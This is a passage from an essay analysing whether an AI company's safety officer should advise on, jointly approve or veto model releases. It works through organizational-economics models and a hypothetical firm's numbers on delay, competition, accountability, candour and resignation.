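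When the decision-maker has evidence of his own, he follows the adviser only if that evidence is inconclusive. Garfagnini and colleagues find that such a decision-maker does better with advice than under a rule that both must vote yes. One reason is that when a project needs two votes, each voter will approve it on weaker evidence than he would demand if deciding alone, because he knows the other must approve it too. Joint approval carries this danger at Larkfield, where the chief executive might sign because he is sure the officer will catch any problem, while she signs because he has seen the engineers' data.

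However, the result doesn't show that advice is safer than joint approval. The adviser in the model is too keen to accept, so the second vote protects the decision-maker from her. An AI developer would add the safety officer's vote to protect the public from a chief executive who may be too keen to launch. The comparison also measures how well the decision-maker does by his own standards. If he cares less about accidents than the public does, the arrangement that is best for him may be bad for the public.

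Garfagnini and colleagues also find that the decision-maker can gain by committing in advance to how he will use the advice, because the adviser then has less reason to slant it. For an AI developer, this finding supports a written rule listing the grounds on which the chief executive may overrule the safety officer.

### Authority and the effort to find problems

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a project will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, if their aims are similar enough. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

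Their main result is that having the final say gives a subordinate more reason to put in effort. Let *E* be the chance that the boss learns enough to make up his own mind, and *b* the benefit to the subordinate of getting the choice she prefers. If the boss makes his own preferred choice instead, she gets a fraction β of that benefit. When he has the final say, her return on extra effort is proportional to (1 − *E*)*b*, because her work matters only if he is uninformed. When she has the final say, it is proportional to (1 − β*E*)*b*, which is larger whenever β is less than 1.

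For instance, if *E* is 50% and β is 40%, her return on effort is 0.5*b* as an adviser and 0.8*b* with the final say. Having the final say therefore gives her 60% more reason to look for problems, and the increase is larger still once the boss responds to giving up the decision by putting in less effort. However, she may choose something he doesn't want.

The worked example leaves this out by assuming that the alert officer catches 8 unsafe models whether she advises or decides. If she expected the chief executive to overrule her and tested less thoroughly, she might catch only 6. He would then have to follow more than 83% of her warnings for her to stop more unsafe models than the compliant officer does with a veto. Having a veto might also make the compliant officer more diligent. If that officer caught 6 instead of 5, the chief executive would have to follow more than 75% of a fully alert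 adviser's warnings for the adviser to do better. Both effects weaken the selection objection, but nobody has measured either at an AI company.

Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't fit release decisions exactly. A veto gives less power than formal authority does in the model, because its holder can stop a release but can't order one. The boss in the model also prefers to do nothing when he has no information, whereas a chief executive who has announced a launch date may prefer to go ahead.

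This affects their argument about urgency, which is that a boss with no time to investigate has to rely more on his subordinate. At Larkfield, the subordinates proposing the project are the product team, and the safety officer is asking for more time. A rush therefore gives more real authority to the people who want to launch.

### Handing over the decision

A boss could also let the better-informed person decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that the boss should prefer this to asking for advice, as long as their aims don't differ too much compared with the boss's own uncertainty. The boss must accept some decisions he dislikes, but no longer has to interpret advice that may be exaggerated.

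In the example, if the alert officer decides, 2 unsafe models are released and 9 safe ones are delayed. A chief executive who roughly shares her aims and knows much less than she does should prefer that to following her advice half the time. But he could get the same result by always following her advice. Garfagnini and colleagues find that, for an uninformed boss with a yes-or-no choice, delegating the decision is no better than asking for advice when the adviser's bias is small.

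Dessein's paper is therefore more useful for the parts of a release that are matters of degree, such as how many customers get access in the first week. A company could let the officer set those limits even if the chief executive kept the decision to launch.

Dessein also finds that a boss who delegates a decision is usually worse off keeping a veto over it. This is not evidence against a safety officer's veto, because the veto in the paper belongs to the boss. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, however, Marino finds that a veto beats delegation if it leads the person proposing projects to drop poor ones he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough.

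That is closer to the position of a product team that must get a model past a safety officer. Suppose the prospect of a veto leads teams to fix or drop 4 of the 10 unsafe models before anyone reviews them. A compliant officer who catches half of the remaining 6 lets 3 through. An alert adviser who deterred nobody would need to win more than 87.5% of the time to do better. Advice can also deter people, particularly if the board reads it.

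### Delay and competition

The most common practical argument against binding rights is that they slow a company down. In the example, the alert officer's veto holds back 9 safe models. If each delay lasted two weeks, the company would lose 18 weeks of sales across 100 releases, compared with 9 weeks under the compliant officer. Customers would also wait longer for useful products, some of which might improve safety elsewhere.

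Competition can also reduce the benefit of waiting. If rivals would soon release equally dangerous versions of half the models that the officer stops, her 8 successful objections prevent only as much harm as 4 would without competition. The veto is then better than having no officer if an unsafe release does more than 2.25 times as much harm as holding back a safe model, up from 1.125 times. That threshold is still very low for a model that could cause mass deaths.

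The argument is stronger when an unsafe release would do modest harm, or when a careful company would fall so far behind that it lost its influence over the industry. A company can respond by applying the officer's right only to models above a stated level of danger, setting deadlines for her review and giving her enough staff to meet them. Removing her right altogether because she might use it slowly would be harder to justify.

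### Accountability

Joint approval lets the chief executive and the officer blame each other, which is one argument for keeping data protection officers as advisers. Joint approval may also make the chief executive less careful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who gives up formal authority has less reason to gather information. A chief executive who expects the officer to catch problems may stop asking the engineers difficult questions.

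Advice avoids some of this, because everyone knows who decided. But a chief executive who only has to hear advice can also say that the experts raised no clear objection, particularly if nobody kept a record. Accountability therefore depends on whether the safety officer's advice is recorded, as well as on which right the officer holds.

Responsibility can also stay reasonably clear under a veto if the chief executive must still personally accept the remaining risk before a launch. Under joint approval, the company could ask each signatory to certify something different. At Larkfield, the officer might certify that the re-test met the standard, while the chief executive certifies that the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the filter later failed, the board would know whose judgement to examine first.

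### Candour

People may tell an officer less if she can stop their project. An engineer who would mention a strange result to an adviser might not tell someone with a veto. If product teams withheld enough information that the alert veto-holder caught only 5 unsafe models, she would stop no more of them than the compliant one.

Aghion and Tirole model this worry. In their model, a subordinate shares early information with a boss only if β is greater than *e*, her own chance of finding out which project is best. If *e* is 60%, she shares the information when β is 70% but keeps it to herself when β is 30%, because a better-informed boss would mostly use it to overrule her.

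The same reasoning applies to the officer when she only advises. If she and the chief executive want very different things, she may hold back a preliminary result that he could use to argue against her. If she has the final say, she benefits from telling him, because he can't use it to overrule her and he might notice something she missed. So a binding right could make the officer more candid with the chief executive, but it could also make the product team less candid with her.

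Which effect is larger probably depends on who runs the tests. If the product team runs them, it can do great damage by withholding results, but it can withhold less when the officer's own staff do the testing. Joint approval would also encourage the team to cooperate, because it would need the officer's signature.

### Resignation and public dissent

An adviser without a veto can threaten to resign, which can be powerful because a safety officer's departure just before a launch would alarm employees, customers and regulators. Suppose the chief executive follows half of the alert adviser's warnings, and she wins one more real dispute by threatening to resign. She then stops 5 unsafe models, as many as the compliant officer with a veto.

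But she can't threaten to resign over every warning and be believed, and she doesn't know which of her warnings are correct. Of the 17 models she flags, 9 are safe, so if she picked one at random to resign over, there would be a 53% chance that it was a false alarm. She would do better to save the threat for the clearest case, but the chief executive is more likely to listen to her about that one anyway.

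Once she has left, she no longer sees the test results and can't object to the next model. Her successor may be more compliant, which is the selection problem again. Leike resigned after GPT-4o had launched, so his resignation could not have delayed that release.

Public dissent lets an officer stay in her job, at least in principle. NASA's safety chief and chief engineer stayed in theirs after refusing to concur with the STS-121 launch. But an officer at an AI company may be unable to explain her objection without revealing trade secrets or describing a flaw that criminals could exploit. She may also lose her job for speaking, and a law against retaliation protects her only if it covers what she said.

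A company could agree in advance to publish that its safety officer had objected, while keeping the technical details private. She could then make her disagreement known without leaking anything or resigning, and the chief executive would have to defend the launch while the officer was still there to assess the next one.
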